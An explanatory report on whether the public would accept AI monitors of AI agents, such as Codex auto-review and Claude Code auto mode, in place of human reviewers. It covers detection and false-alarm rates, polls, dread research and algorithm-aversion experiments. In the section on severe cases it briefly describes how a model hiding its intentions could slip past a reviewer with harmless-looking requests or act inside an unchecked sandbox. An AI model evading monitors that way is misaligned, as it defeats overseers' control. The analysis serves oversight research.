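# Public resistance to AI-based oversight that outperforms human oversight

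## What does it mean for automated oversight to outperform human oversight?

Automated oversight of AI is the use of software, usually a second AI system, to check what an AI system does and to stop or correct it when it goes wrong. People used to do nearly all of this checking and still do much of it, but AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) now act faster than people can follow, and developers have begun to hand the checking to machines. Whether the public would accept this, even where the machine catches more, depends partly on attitudes and partly on measurement, because "catches more" can mean several things.

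A coding agent left running for a day may take thousands of actions, such as opening files, running small programs and fetching web pages. Nearly all are harmless, but one might delete a database or send a password to a stranger's server. The company using the agent can have either a person or another AI system decide which actions to stop. OpenAI began offering its users the second option in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer where it needs no permission, and has to ask before it acts outside. Users previously answered these requests themselves, but now a separate agent can. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the AI reviewer, which approved 713 and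 denied 7. Codex found a safer route after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Without the AI reviewer, the user would have faced all 720 requests.

### People, machines and the loop

Human oversight means people checking an automated system's actions, with the power to stop or correct them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that oversight must be deliberate and assigned to people. They judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Software can assist human overseers, but in automated oversight it makes the judgement itself. The monitor is the person or system that checks each action and flags the bad ones.

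The EU's AI Act requires that "natural persons" be able to oversee high-risk AI effectively. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* lists what those people must be able to do, including overriding the system's output and stopping it. On a plain reading, a better AI monitor could help these people but not replace them.

Engineers and lawyers describe a person's role in overseeing an automated system by its relation to a "loop", but they use the terms loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A system that waits for a click therefore has a human in the loop, while one that allows ten seconds for a veto has a human on the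 loop, though the two may feel similar to the person using them. Some writers also speak of a human over the loop, who sets goals and limits beforehand and reviews results in bulk afterwards. Baum and Laux count both activities as being on the loop. They argue that reviewing afterwards differs from live watching only in its delay, but that setting limits beforehand is a different kind of control because it shapes which decisions the system may make rather than correcting any single one.

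Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" every time, and does so without thinking, is in the loop because the process requires their click, but oversees nothing. They also reserve "human oversight" for the corrective role, which is narrower than ordinary usage, since most people would call a careful approver an overseer. In the Codex case, the AI reviewer has taken over approval, and the user has moved from in the loop to somewhere on or over it.

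### Why anyone wanted machines to do the checking

Scalable oversight, the research field behind this shift, looks for ways to supervise AI on work that people cannot check unaided. Many of these methods use AI assistance. The problem first appeared as a shortage of time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) uses the example of an office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its designers would reward it according to how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours. That would take too long for every training example, so they use quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible, which the robot can satisfy by hiding the mess. The paper also raised the possibility that an agent might act too often or too fast for a person to judge its actions at all. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, report that today's agents already produce intermediate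 steps faster than users can meaningfully review them.

Later work addressed a shortage of skill, which adding reviewers would not solve. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. In the paper's experiment, people answered hard multiple-choice questions with help from a chat assistant that often made mistakes. They scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with results from four participants on each of two tasks, but it showed that an unreliable machine can still help a person to judge. One of the more ambitious proposals is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against an answer and a human judge picks the winner.

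A person still gives the verdict in debate, but not for the great majority of requests in the Codex arrangement. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production. The companies have put a simpler system into daily use, in which a model approves or rejects a proposed action without a person making the individual decision. Someone could object to this system without objecting to debate.

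### Two rates, two costs

A monitor can make two kinds of mistake, so describing its accuracy takes two numbers. The detection rate is the share of harmful or wrong cases that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable cases that it flags. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and a strict monitor and a lenient monitor each check all of them.

| | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Acceptable, flagged | Acceptable, passed | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
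|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict monitor | 90 | 10 | 495 | 9,405 | 90% | 5% |
| Lenient monitor | 70 | 30 | 99 | 9,801 | 70% | 1% |

The strict monitor prevents 20 more harmful actions but causes 396 more needless stoppages, so it is the better choice only if one miss does more harm than about 20 false alarms (396 ÷ 20 = 19.8). That is surely true for a program that might leak medical records, but probably not for one that renames holiday photographs.

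Overall accuracy is no help here, because a monitor that never flags anything would be right about 99% of these actions. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) describes this problem for rare events in general. The detection rate alone is no better. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) tested AI monitors on written chains of reasoning, and the model with the highest detection rate found 97.2% of the faulty chains but flagged 94.5% of all chains, with a false-alarm rate of 92.2%.

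The mix of cases matters as much as the costs. If *p* is the share of cases that are harmful, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

*pD* / (*pD* + (1 − *p*)*F*),

a formula that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) applies to the monitoring of AI agents. For the strict monitor it gives 15%: about five flags in six are mistaken. Now let only 10 of the 10,000 actions be harmful, and leave both monitors as they are. The share of correct flags falls below 2%, and a miss must cost about 200 false alarms, where before it was 20, for the strict monitor to be worth having. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) found the same effect in real detectors. With attacks in 2% of cases, a detector that looked good on the usual summary score raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. The kind of harmless case counted too: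 the detector's flags were correct 11.7% of the time when the harmless cases were ordinary ones and 3.9% when they were all difficult ones.

A monitor's detection and false alarm rates can also vary between sets of tasks. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested whether AI monitors could tell when an agent's run contained something its user should know about. The monitor Kimi K3 detected 76% of such runs with 22% false alarms on one set of tasks, and 50% with 40% false alarms on another.

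The number of actions to review also matters, and it usually favours the machine. Suppose a very careful person detects 95% of the harmful actions they review, but has time for only 500 of the 10,000. If the harmful actions are scattered at random, they will find about five. The lenient monitor is much worse at judging any single action, but it finds 70. Limited capacity can also reverse a ranking between two machines. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) works through an example in which a team sees a million cases a month, 1% of them bad, and loses $10 for each false alarm and $100 for each miss. When the team could review only 5,000 cases, the model that ranked cases better overall left it about $4,500 worse off than the other model did.

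Finally, the value of flagging a problem depends on what the response achieves. *RESCUE* (2026) tested monitors that watch AI-controlled robots for signs of failure. The monitors came out ahead on measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. But once the drawbacks of intervening were included, using the monitors did not beat leaving the robot alone in any of 15 comparisons.

A claim that automated oversight outperforms human oversight should mean that its misses and false alarms together do less harm when both review the same stream of cases with the same power to intervene. Published comparisons seldom include all the data needed to show this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands while an AI monitor stopped 89%, but it gives no matching false-alarm rate for the testers. The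 gap is so wide that the missing rate probably would not reverse the conclusion, though it could if the gap were narrow.

Whether automated oversight outperforms human oversight also depends on which humans it is compared with. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that in an earlier version of the monitor, a second, slower check cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic calls the result a substantial improvement for users who had switched off approval, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully reviewed every action.

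### Better on average, worse when it counts

An overseer can catch more harmful actions than another and still let through more harm, if the ones it misses are more severe. Suppose 95 of the 100 harmful actions are minor, such as overwriting a scratch file, and five are severe, such as wiping a customer database. An AI monitor catches 94 of the minor actions and one of the severe ones. A person catches 56 minor and four severe, with the same number of false alarms. The AI monitor's detection rate is 95% and the person's is 60%. But if a minor action does one unit of harm and a severe one does 100, the AI monitor lets through 401 units of harm and the person lets through 139.

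The worry behind this invented example is practical, because severe cases are rare and evaluators have few of them to test on. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's internal traffic contains too few dangerous scenarios to measure safety, so they used partly synthetic ones. Even a monitor that catches all 50 severe cases in a test could, at the usual 95% confidence level, miss almost 6% of such cases. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

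An automated monitor can outperform human oversight in a weaker or a stronger sense. In the weaker sense, its errors do less total harm on the cases measured so far. In the stronger sense, it catches at least as many problems at every level of severity and raises no more false alarms. Someone who rejects a monitor that is better only in the weaker sense may be guarding against rare disasters. It is harder to find a safety reason to reject one that is better in the stronger sense, unless one doubts the figures.

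### Doing a task and checking a task

Most of what researchers know about public attitudes concerns machines that do a job without a person checking them, such as driverless cars, pilotless aircraft and systems that diagnose patients without a doctor. The Codex reviewer instead checks another machine. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between a task layer, where the work happens, and an oversight layer, from which people monitor the work and intervene. The Codex reviewer changes only the oversight layer. OpenAI's documentation for the feature, *Auto-review*, calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". The coding agent may do only what it could already do with approval, but an AI now decides whether to approve instead of a person.

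Attitudes to driverless cars are a partial guide to attitudes to AI monitors. If people dislike leaving serious decisions to machines as such, they should dislike it in both cases. But the cases differ in ways that could push opinion in either direction. A human check often reassures people about an automated task, and automating the check removes that reassurance. A monitor's worst failures are also harder to see and count than car crashes, because they are the cases it never flagged. And the monitor may be misled by whatever misled the system it watches. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes this point about agents that monitor other agents, which face the same risks as the agents they monitor. A car that replaces a driver has no close parallel to these shared errors.

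On the other hand, people who are nervous about AI might welcome an automated monitor as one more restraint on a machine. Public acceptance would then depend largely on whether the monitor joins a human reviewer or replaces one, and replacement is harder to accept.

### The hypothesis

This report examines the hypothesis that dread and unfamiliarity lead people to prefer human control of AI even when human control is less safe. Dread is the sense that a hazard is uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly imposed. Unfamiliarity is the sense that a hazard is new, hard to observe, delayed in its effects and poorly understood. The hypothesis combines a claim about what people choose with a claim about why, and either could be true without the other.

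These observations would count in its favour:

- People who accept that the automated monitor makes fewer costly errors, severe ones included, still choose the human.
- With stated performance held equal, the preference for a human is stronger for the hazards that people dread more or know less about.
- An experiment that changes only how dreadful or how strange a system seems also changes who people want in charge of it.
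- The preference fades as people get used to a system whose error rates have not changed.

And these would count against it:

- The preference disappears once people believe the performance figures. They were then doubting the evidence, and were not giving up safety knowingly.
- People insist on a human just as firmly for dull, familiar decisions with little at stake.
- The preference disappears when a named person or company must answer for the monitor's mistakes, or when those affected can appeal. Accountability would then explain it better than dread.
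- The people most afraid of AI are the keenest to have machines watching it.

An ordinary poll question, such as whether humans should always stay in control of AI, can't distinguish people who would give up a great deal of safety to keep a human in charge from people who assume that the human is safer. Both groups will answer yes because the question doesn't mention any loss of safety.

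## Do people want humans in control because AI is dreaded and unfamiliar?

Large majorities tell pollsters they want humans in control of AI, though pollsters seldom specify how well the human or the machine performs. The proposed explanation, that people dread AI and find it unfamiliar, comes from separate research that psychologists began in the 1970s on nuclear power, pesticides and other hazards.

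### What the pollsters asked

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 US adults that the research centre AP-NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September 2026. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the US government, with similar shares among Democrats and Republicans. But about as many said the same of protecting American workers, and respondents did not have to choose between priorities. "Human control" could also mean anything from having a human in the loop to having a person set the rules and leave the monitoring to software.

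In a Johns Hopkins poll of June 2026, over 70% of respondents wanted a right to deal with a human. People can want that for reasons that have little to do with error rates, such as being heard or having someone to appeal to.

The answers a poll offers can inflate its result. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 US adults surveyed in July and August 2025 were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". That figure combines those who were extremely (31%), very (27%) and somewhat (27%) concerned. The only other answers were "not at all concerned" and being unfamiliar with the topic, so anyone who felt slightly uneasy counted as concerned. Counting only the extremely and very concerned gives 58%.

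People still strongly prefer human control when asked about particular decisions. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, fewer than one in ten US adults would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans, college admission or parole without human supervision. Most respondents had some experience with the technology, since 72% had used at least one major AI tool.

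*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) asked Swiss adults to choose between arrangements for seven kinds of decision, including setting an insurance premium, picking job applicants to interview and releasing a prisoner. These choices are more informative than a rating of concern. A sample of 1,514 people answered in January and February 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and a second sample of 1,488 answered in July and August 2023. The table averages their answers over the seven decisions and leaves out the few who didn't know.

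| Best way to make the decision | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI decides, a human always checks and can intervene | 30% | 26% |
| A human decides, with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| A human alone, without AI | 18% | 26% |

Most people in both years wanted some mixture of human and machine. The clearest change was that the group wanting no AI at all grew. The survey didn't offer the option of an AI decision checked by another AI, so it can't show how many of those who wanted a check needed a person to do it.

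People who already use AI seem more willing to hand work over to it, at least in daily life. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 US adults with experience of AI between April and July 2026. Each considered nine tasks, from booking travel to getting emotional support, and said how much of the task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. In 41% of the answers they wanted it to do a lot or everything, and in 16% nothing. The sample was partly recruited through the researchers' own contacts, and 62% had a positive view of AI. Those who wanted at least a little automation also described in their own words how the AI should go about the task, and they explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override what it did in only 9% of the usable descriptions. People may ask for oversight much more often when a pollster suggests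 it, though the AP-NORC question is unlikely to make them think of tasks like booking a flight.

In a poll published in March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans whom they would rely on to read medical scans even if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Of those polled, 81% chose AI and a human together, 14% a human alone and 3% AI alone. People who chose both may well believe that two readers catch more than one, in which case they weren't giving up accuracy. Only the 14% clearly accepted lower accuracy to have a human, and a one-line supposition may not have convinced all of them that AI was more accurate. Experiments that give people actual error rates are a better test.

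No published poll seems to have asked whether people would accept one AI system supervising another. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, which surveyed 2,000 US adults, comes closest. Respondents very strongly favoured monitoring the most powerful AI systems, and chose which of six kinds of organisation they would trust to manage them. Their answers show who they think should be responsible, but that organisation could still use either people or software to do the monitoring. The Swiss survey offers an indirect hint, because one of its seven decisions, spotting fake news on a social network, is a monitoring job. About 40% of respondents found the use of AI there entirely acceptable, while only about 3% would accept AI without human oversight for the decision to stop a patient's therapy. However, the fake-news detector checks people's posts rather than another AI system, and its mistakes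 do fairly little harm.

### How psychologists measure dread

Paul Slovic, an American psychologist, and his colleagues wanted to know why the public feared some technologies that specialists considered fairly safe. They treated perceived risk as something to measure with rating scales, an approach known as the psychometric paradigm. Slovic summed up a decade of results in *Perception of Risk* (1987). The method has four steps:

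1. People rate a list of hazards for overall riskiness and say how strictly the government should regulate each.
2. They rate every hazard on a set of characteristics. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists the nine in the original study of 30 activities and technologies, which include whether people take the risk voluntarily, how new it is, how much control they have over it and whether it kills one at a time or many at once. A later version used 81 hazards and 18 characteristics.
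3. The researchers average the ratings over people, which gives each hazard a profile of 18 numbers.
4. They look for characteristics that rise and fall together from one hazard to the next, using a technique called factor analysis.

The last step replaces the 18 numbers with two or three. If *x*<sub>hk</sub> is the rating of hazard *h* on characteristic *k*, measured from the average for that characteristic, then

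*x*<sub>hk</sub> ≈ *a*<sub>k</sub>*D*<sub>h</sub> + *b*<sub>k</sub>*U*<sub>h</sub>.

*D* and *U* are the hazard's scores on two factors, and *a* and *b* express how closely each characteristic is related to each factor. The calculation groups the characteristics, and researchers then name the factors. Slovic called the larger factor dread risk and the other unknown risk. In the hypothesis, dread and unfamiliarity refer to these two factors. Some studies add a third factor for the number of people exposed. Nuclear power scores high on both dread and unknown risk, while bicycles score low on both.

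In the 1987 paper, different groups rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power 1st, while experts in risk assessment ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays 7th and the League members ranked them 22nd, although radiation is the worry in both cases. The experts' rankings followed the number of deaths a year quite closely. Lay people could estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of risk depended more on the hazards' other characteristics. All the groups rated these characteristics similarly, including those of nuclear power, but they disagreed about whether being involuntary or potentially catastrophic makes a hazard riskier.

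The higher a hazard's dread score, the more people wanted its risks reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. This is the main reason to expect dread to matter for the oversight of AI, but the correlation is between average ratings of different hazards. It shows that people want tighter rules for nuclear power than for bicycles, but not that the individuals who dread nuclear power most want the tightest rules, or that dread causes them to want those rules.

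### Accidents as signals

The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 killed nobody at the time, and specialists expected few if any later cancer deaths. But it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and much greater opposition to nuclear power, and Slovic thought no other American accident had been as costly to society. He argued that a train crash may kill many people and change little because everybody roughly understands how and how often trains crash, while a small accident in an unfamiliar system can make people think that the experts don't understand it either and that worse accidents will follow. Slovic called this warning the accident's signal value, and found that it was greatest for hazards high in both dread and unknown risk.

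If the public sees AI in the same way, people could stop accepting an AI monitor after a single failure. A destructive command that gets past a human reviewer looks like one tired person's mistake, but if it gets past an AI monitor, people may wonder what else the monitor has let through, and where. That reaction may be reasonable, because thousands of companies may run copies of the same monitor, which would all share its weaknesses.

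Three Mile Island also counts against the idea that human control is reassuring in itself. The emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators misread the state of the reactor and cut the cooling back. The presidential commission that investigated concluded that the accident would have stayed minor if they had left it running. Yet the public reacted against nuclear power far more than against the practice of letting operators overrule a safety system.

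### Hiding the word "nuclear"

People may oppose nuclear power because they dread it or because they overestimate how many people it kills. Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, tried to separate these two explanations by asking 1,226 Americans to design an electricity supply for the United States in 2050. Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power* reports that participants could combine wind, solar, nuclear, natural gas, and coal with or without carbon capture, but had to meet the whole country's demand and halve emissions from power generation. Half of them saw each technology's name beside figures for its risks, and the other half saw only the figures. Dove and Clark, in *Public’s Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, stress that both groups learned how many people had died in the worst accident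 involving each technology, so even the group without names knew that one of its options could go badly wrong.

People who saw the names gave nuclear power a share of the electricity mix 6.6 percentage points smaller than those who didn't. Abdulla and colleagues estimate that dread leads people to choose 40% less nuclear generation for 2050 than they otherwise would.

Because the researchers hid the names from half the sample, the difference between the groups is good evidence that the word "nuclear" changed people's choices. It is weaker evidence that dread was the reason. The word also brings to mind radioactive waste, nuclear weapons, reactors that ran years over schedule and companies that people distrust. Some participants may have stopped believing the death figures once they knew the figures were about nuclear power, which would be doubt about the evidence rather than dread. The 6.6-point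 difference includes all the effects of seeing the name, and dread is probably a large part of it. People who saw the name cut back on nuclear power but did not give it up.

### Where AI falls on these scales

Writers on AI often assume that it belongs near nuclear power on Slovic's map. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026), a study of US adults, describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, but as a theoretical starting point rather than a measured result. *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* presents ratings that could be used to check the assumption, the Basel Risk Norms, for which people rated 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on nine of the usual characteristics.

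Many people do fear the kind of harm that the dread factor describes. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a September 2026 poll in which most Americans worried that AI models will act on their own to harm people. But people may worry more about immediate harms. DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by Zurich's universities, summarises three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants were more concerned about harms such as job losses and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and their concern about these immediate harms stayed high even after they had read dramatic warnings. Job losses are a serious worry, but a fairly familiar one, unlike a reactor meltdown.

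The most detailed application of rating scales to AI comes from Germany. In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) showed 1,100 people short statements about what AI might do or cause in the next decade, such as "AI raises living standards". Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements for personal risk, usefulness and how positive or negative the development would be overall. Across the statements, perceived risk and usefulness together accounted for 96% of the differences in the overall judgement, and usefulness had the larger weight (0.71, against −0.50 for risk).

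*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) found that the German public saw AI as more risky than beneficial. On a scale from −100 to +100, the public's average ratings were +35 for risk, −5 for benefit and −20 for overall value. Perceived benefit was nevertheless more strongly linked to the overall judgement. Across individuals, a difference in perceived benefit went with about twice as large a difference in overall value as an equal difference in perceived risk. Among 119 academic AI experts, the ratio was about three to one. The public also rated humans losing control of AI as more likely than the experts did. Somebody who believes this is likely has a reason to want human control, whether or not they dread AI.

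If benefit matters that much, people might accept an AI monitor that frightens them, provided they can see that it catches things. That would suggest dread isn't the main obstacle, but the German ratings are only weak evidence for this. They are correlations, and asking people whether something is "useful" and then whether it is "positive" is nearly asking the same question twice. People who saw more benefit also tended to see less risk, so one general feeling about AI could explain all three ratings. Brauner and colleagues didn't ask about dread, novelty or control as separate characteristics. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) likewise found that perceptions of AI varied along two opposed dimensions, its risk to society and its value to society. Neither study shows that Slovic's factors fail for AI, because factor analysis can only group the questions that researchers ask.

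Research on other new hazards gives better grounds for doubt. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) analysed how Americans rated COVID-19, mpox (formerly called monkeypox) and the vaccines against them on nine characteristics. For all four, dread, catastrophic impact and fatal consequences grouped together, as did being unknown to the public and to scientists. But for two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. *Credible Threat*, a study of coronavirus and climate change, found no clear set of factors with the usual analysis. Moral judgements grouped with dread, and for climate change so did ratings of how well people knew the risk.

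Slovic's dread factor includes lack of control, which is a problem for the hypothesis that dread explains the wish for human control. If people want AI under control because they dread it, then part of the explanation is just that they want it under control because it seems out of control. The pandemic ratings suggest a way to avoid this circularity, which is to treat control separately and see whether fear of catastrophe still makes a difference to the wish for human control. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous but manageable might be content to have a machine manage it.

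### What dread would mean for an AI monitor

If people do dread AI, that could give them reason to reject an AI monitor or to want one. Their dread may extend to anything called AI, since someone who fears that AI systems will act on their own has reason to fear that the monitor will too, or that it will side with the system it watches. But if they dread only the AI being monitored, they should want whichever monitor misses the fewest problems, and so might insist on a machine. Slovic's link between dread and strict regulation fits either possibility, because strict regulation could mean requiring a human signature on every decision or having software check every action faster than a human could.

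To find out which is more common, researchers would have to measure how much each person dreads AI and then ask that same person to choose an overseer. CBS News asked about fear and Rutgers asked who should make decisions, but they polled different people.

The differences between decisions partly support dread as an explanation. In the Swiss survey's second wave, about 40% wanted humans alone to decide on releasing prisoners, stopping a therapy, diagnosing a patient or choosing job applicants, well above the average for all seven decisions. Most of these decisions are grave, but choosing applicants to interview is a familiar office task that puts no lives at risk. Among the tasks that Wheeler and colleagues described, people most often refused any automation for mental health and emotional support (32% of answers, against 10% for travel). In all these cases, someone has to understand a particular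 person. People may think AI is bad at that, or that a human ought to do it however good the AI is. Dread could still play a part, because it includes a sense of unfairness and many people fear that a hiring algorithm would treat them unfairly. The surveys can't separate these reasons, because nobody told the respondents that the human and the AI would perform equally well.

Researchers have more evidence about unfamiliarity, but the results conflict. In a YouGov poll, 52% of Americans who use AI daily said they would definitely or probably let it negotiate the price of a major purchase without human oversight, compared with 8% of those who never use it. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a given task wanted more of that task automated, even after controlling for how much they trusted it. The difference was small, about 0.16 points on a five-point scale,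 compared with 0.47 for each extra point of trust. General familiarity with language models made no significant difference. These findings are all correlational, and people could be using AI because they are already comfortable leaving things to it.

The change over time goes against the hypothesis. By the summer of 2023, 96% of the Swiss sample had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it, yet more people than before wanted decisions made without AI. If unfamiliarity were the main reason for wanting a human, that share should have fallen. Baumann and colleagues call the change an association, since much else happened in those 17 months, and the AI that people had in mind in 2023 differed from the AI of early 2022. Using a chatbot may also do little to reduce unknown risk in Slovic's sense, because a person can talk to one every day without learning how an AI system would judge a loan application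 or how often a monitor misses something.

Experiments could settle more than any of these surveys, but the existing ones fall short. Hoes and Gilardi varied how alarming a picture of AI people saw, but their reported results cover what people worried about, not whom they wanted in charge. Abdulla and colleagues had people make a real choice, but between power stations. Their design could be adapted to AI monitors quite easily. Participants would see the misses and false alarms of two overseers, and only half the participants would learn that one was a person and the other an AI. If the AI got less support when it was identified, the difference would show the label's effect at a fixed level of performance. Measuring dread as well would show whether the most frightened people moved towards the human or towards the overseer that missed less.

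## Do people still choose the human when told the machine is more accurate?

Some people still choose the human, but fewer than the term "algorithm aversion" suggests. Psychologists use the term to describe people preferring a human judge to an algorithm that performs at least as well. They have studied it mostly with forecasts, advice and decisions about individuals, and in several of the best-known experiments most people chose the machine.

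### Betting on a forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, made the term popular with five experiments on 2,367 people. The first, with 361 participants, went as follows:

1. Participants played the part of an admissions officer at a business school. From the application files of real past students, they had to predict how well each student had done compared with classmates. They learned that analysts had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same information.
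2. The researchers split them at random into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answers. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the right answers, a third saw both their own forecasts and the model's, and the last had no practice round.
3. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast that came close enough. They had to use the same forecaster for all ten.

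The model was more accurate in all five experiments. People's average error was 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked American states by their number of departing air passengers. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't. For 83% of the 741 people who saw both the human and the model make forecasts, the model did better in the practice round. Even this 83% chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, a difference that was statistically clear in three of the four experiments that could test it.

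Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing it make mistakes. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among participants who hadn't seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing the human's larger errors clearly lowered confidence in the human in only one of four experiments. Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the larger of the two air-travel experiments, participants without practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it ranked six correctly.

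The experiments are weaker evidence that people knowingly give up accuracy. Nobody told participants the two average errors, so they had to judge from 10 or 15 cases. In the first experiment, those who had seen both forecasters were about equally confident in each, so many of them hadn't concluded that the model was better. The larger air-travel experiment gives a cleaner comparison. Among people who thought the model would be exactly right more often than they would, 63% of those who hadn't seen it perform bet on it. Of those who had seen it perform, mistakes included, 55% bet on it and 45% bet on themselves.

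Choosing one's own judgement over a model's is also different from choosing that of a human overseer, who would normally be a stranger. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people bet on the model more often when the alternative was another participant's forecasts than when it was their own, although this compares results from separate experiments.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, removed any difference in quality between human and machine. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth, but some participants read that it came from other people and the rest that it came from an algorithm. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards it:

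weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average weight was 0.45 for the algorithm's advice and 0.30 for other people's. Someone who first guessed 140 pounds would have moved to about 150 on the algorithm's advice and 147 on other people's. The algorithm also had more influence when people forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result about attraction, and on average the researchers expected people to give the human advice more weight.

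Logg and colleagues also used the air-travel task from Dietvorst and colleagues, but didn't let participants see either forecaster perform. When choosing which estimate to bet on, 88% preferred the algorithm's to another participant's, and 66% preferred it to their own. This fits the earlier results better than the two papers' titles suggest, because participants in the 2015 experiments who hadn't seen the model make mistakes also tended to prefer it or be indifferent. Much of the apparent conflict comes from whether people choose before or after they see the algorithm make mistakes.

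The public is likely to hear about an AI monitor mainly when it fails. The participants who turned against the forecasting model had seen both its good and bad forecasts, but a news report about a deleted database would seldom mention the thousands of commands the monitor had rightly stopped. However, many of a monitor's misses do no visible damage and never reach the news, and Dietvorst and colleagues expect people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors they don't see.

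Professionals may be harder to persuade than the public. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of an online panel. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, so they forecast less accurately than the lay people when the advice came from an algorithm.

### When people prefer the machine

In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants in all, to try to explain why findings differ. They proposed that people prefer AI when it seems more capable than a human at the task and the task doesn't seem to call for treating someone as an individual. Where both conditions held, the average effect was *d* = 0.27 in favour of AI. Otherwise it was *d* = −0.50, in favour of humans.

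The statistic *d*, called Cohen's *d*, puts results from different scales into a common unit. In its simplest form it is

*d* = (average rating of AI − average rating of humans) / standard deviation of the ratings,

where the standard deviation measures how widely ratings are spread. If people rate an adviser from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, then *d* = 0.27 is a lead of 0.4 points for AI and *d* = −0.50 a lead of 0.75 points for humans. Both leave a lot of overlap. With bell-shaped ratings, a randomly chosen rating of AI would beat a randomly chosen rating of a human 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

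The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives the average for each combination of conditions, here after the removal of eight extreme results:

| | Individual treatment seems unnecessary | Individual treatment seems necessary |
|---|---|---|
| AI seems more capable | 0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI seems less capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The top right cell, where people preferred humans although AI seemed better at the job, bears most directly on whether accuracy is enough. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of patients who want a doctor to look for skin cancer even where AI is more accurate. But only 27 of the results belong in that cell. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* also explains that a group of coders judged whether AI was "more capable" at each task, so the participants may have disagreed.

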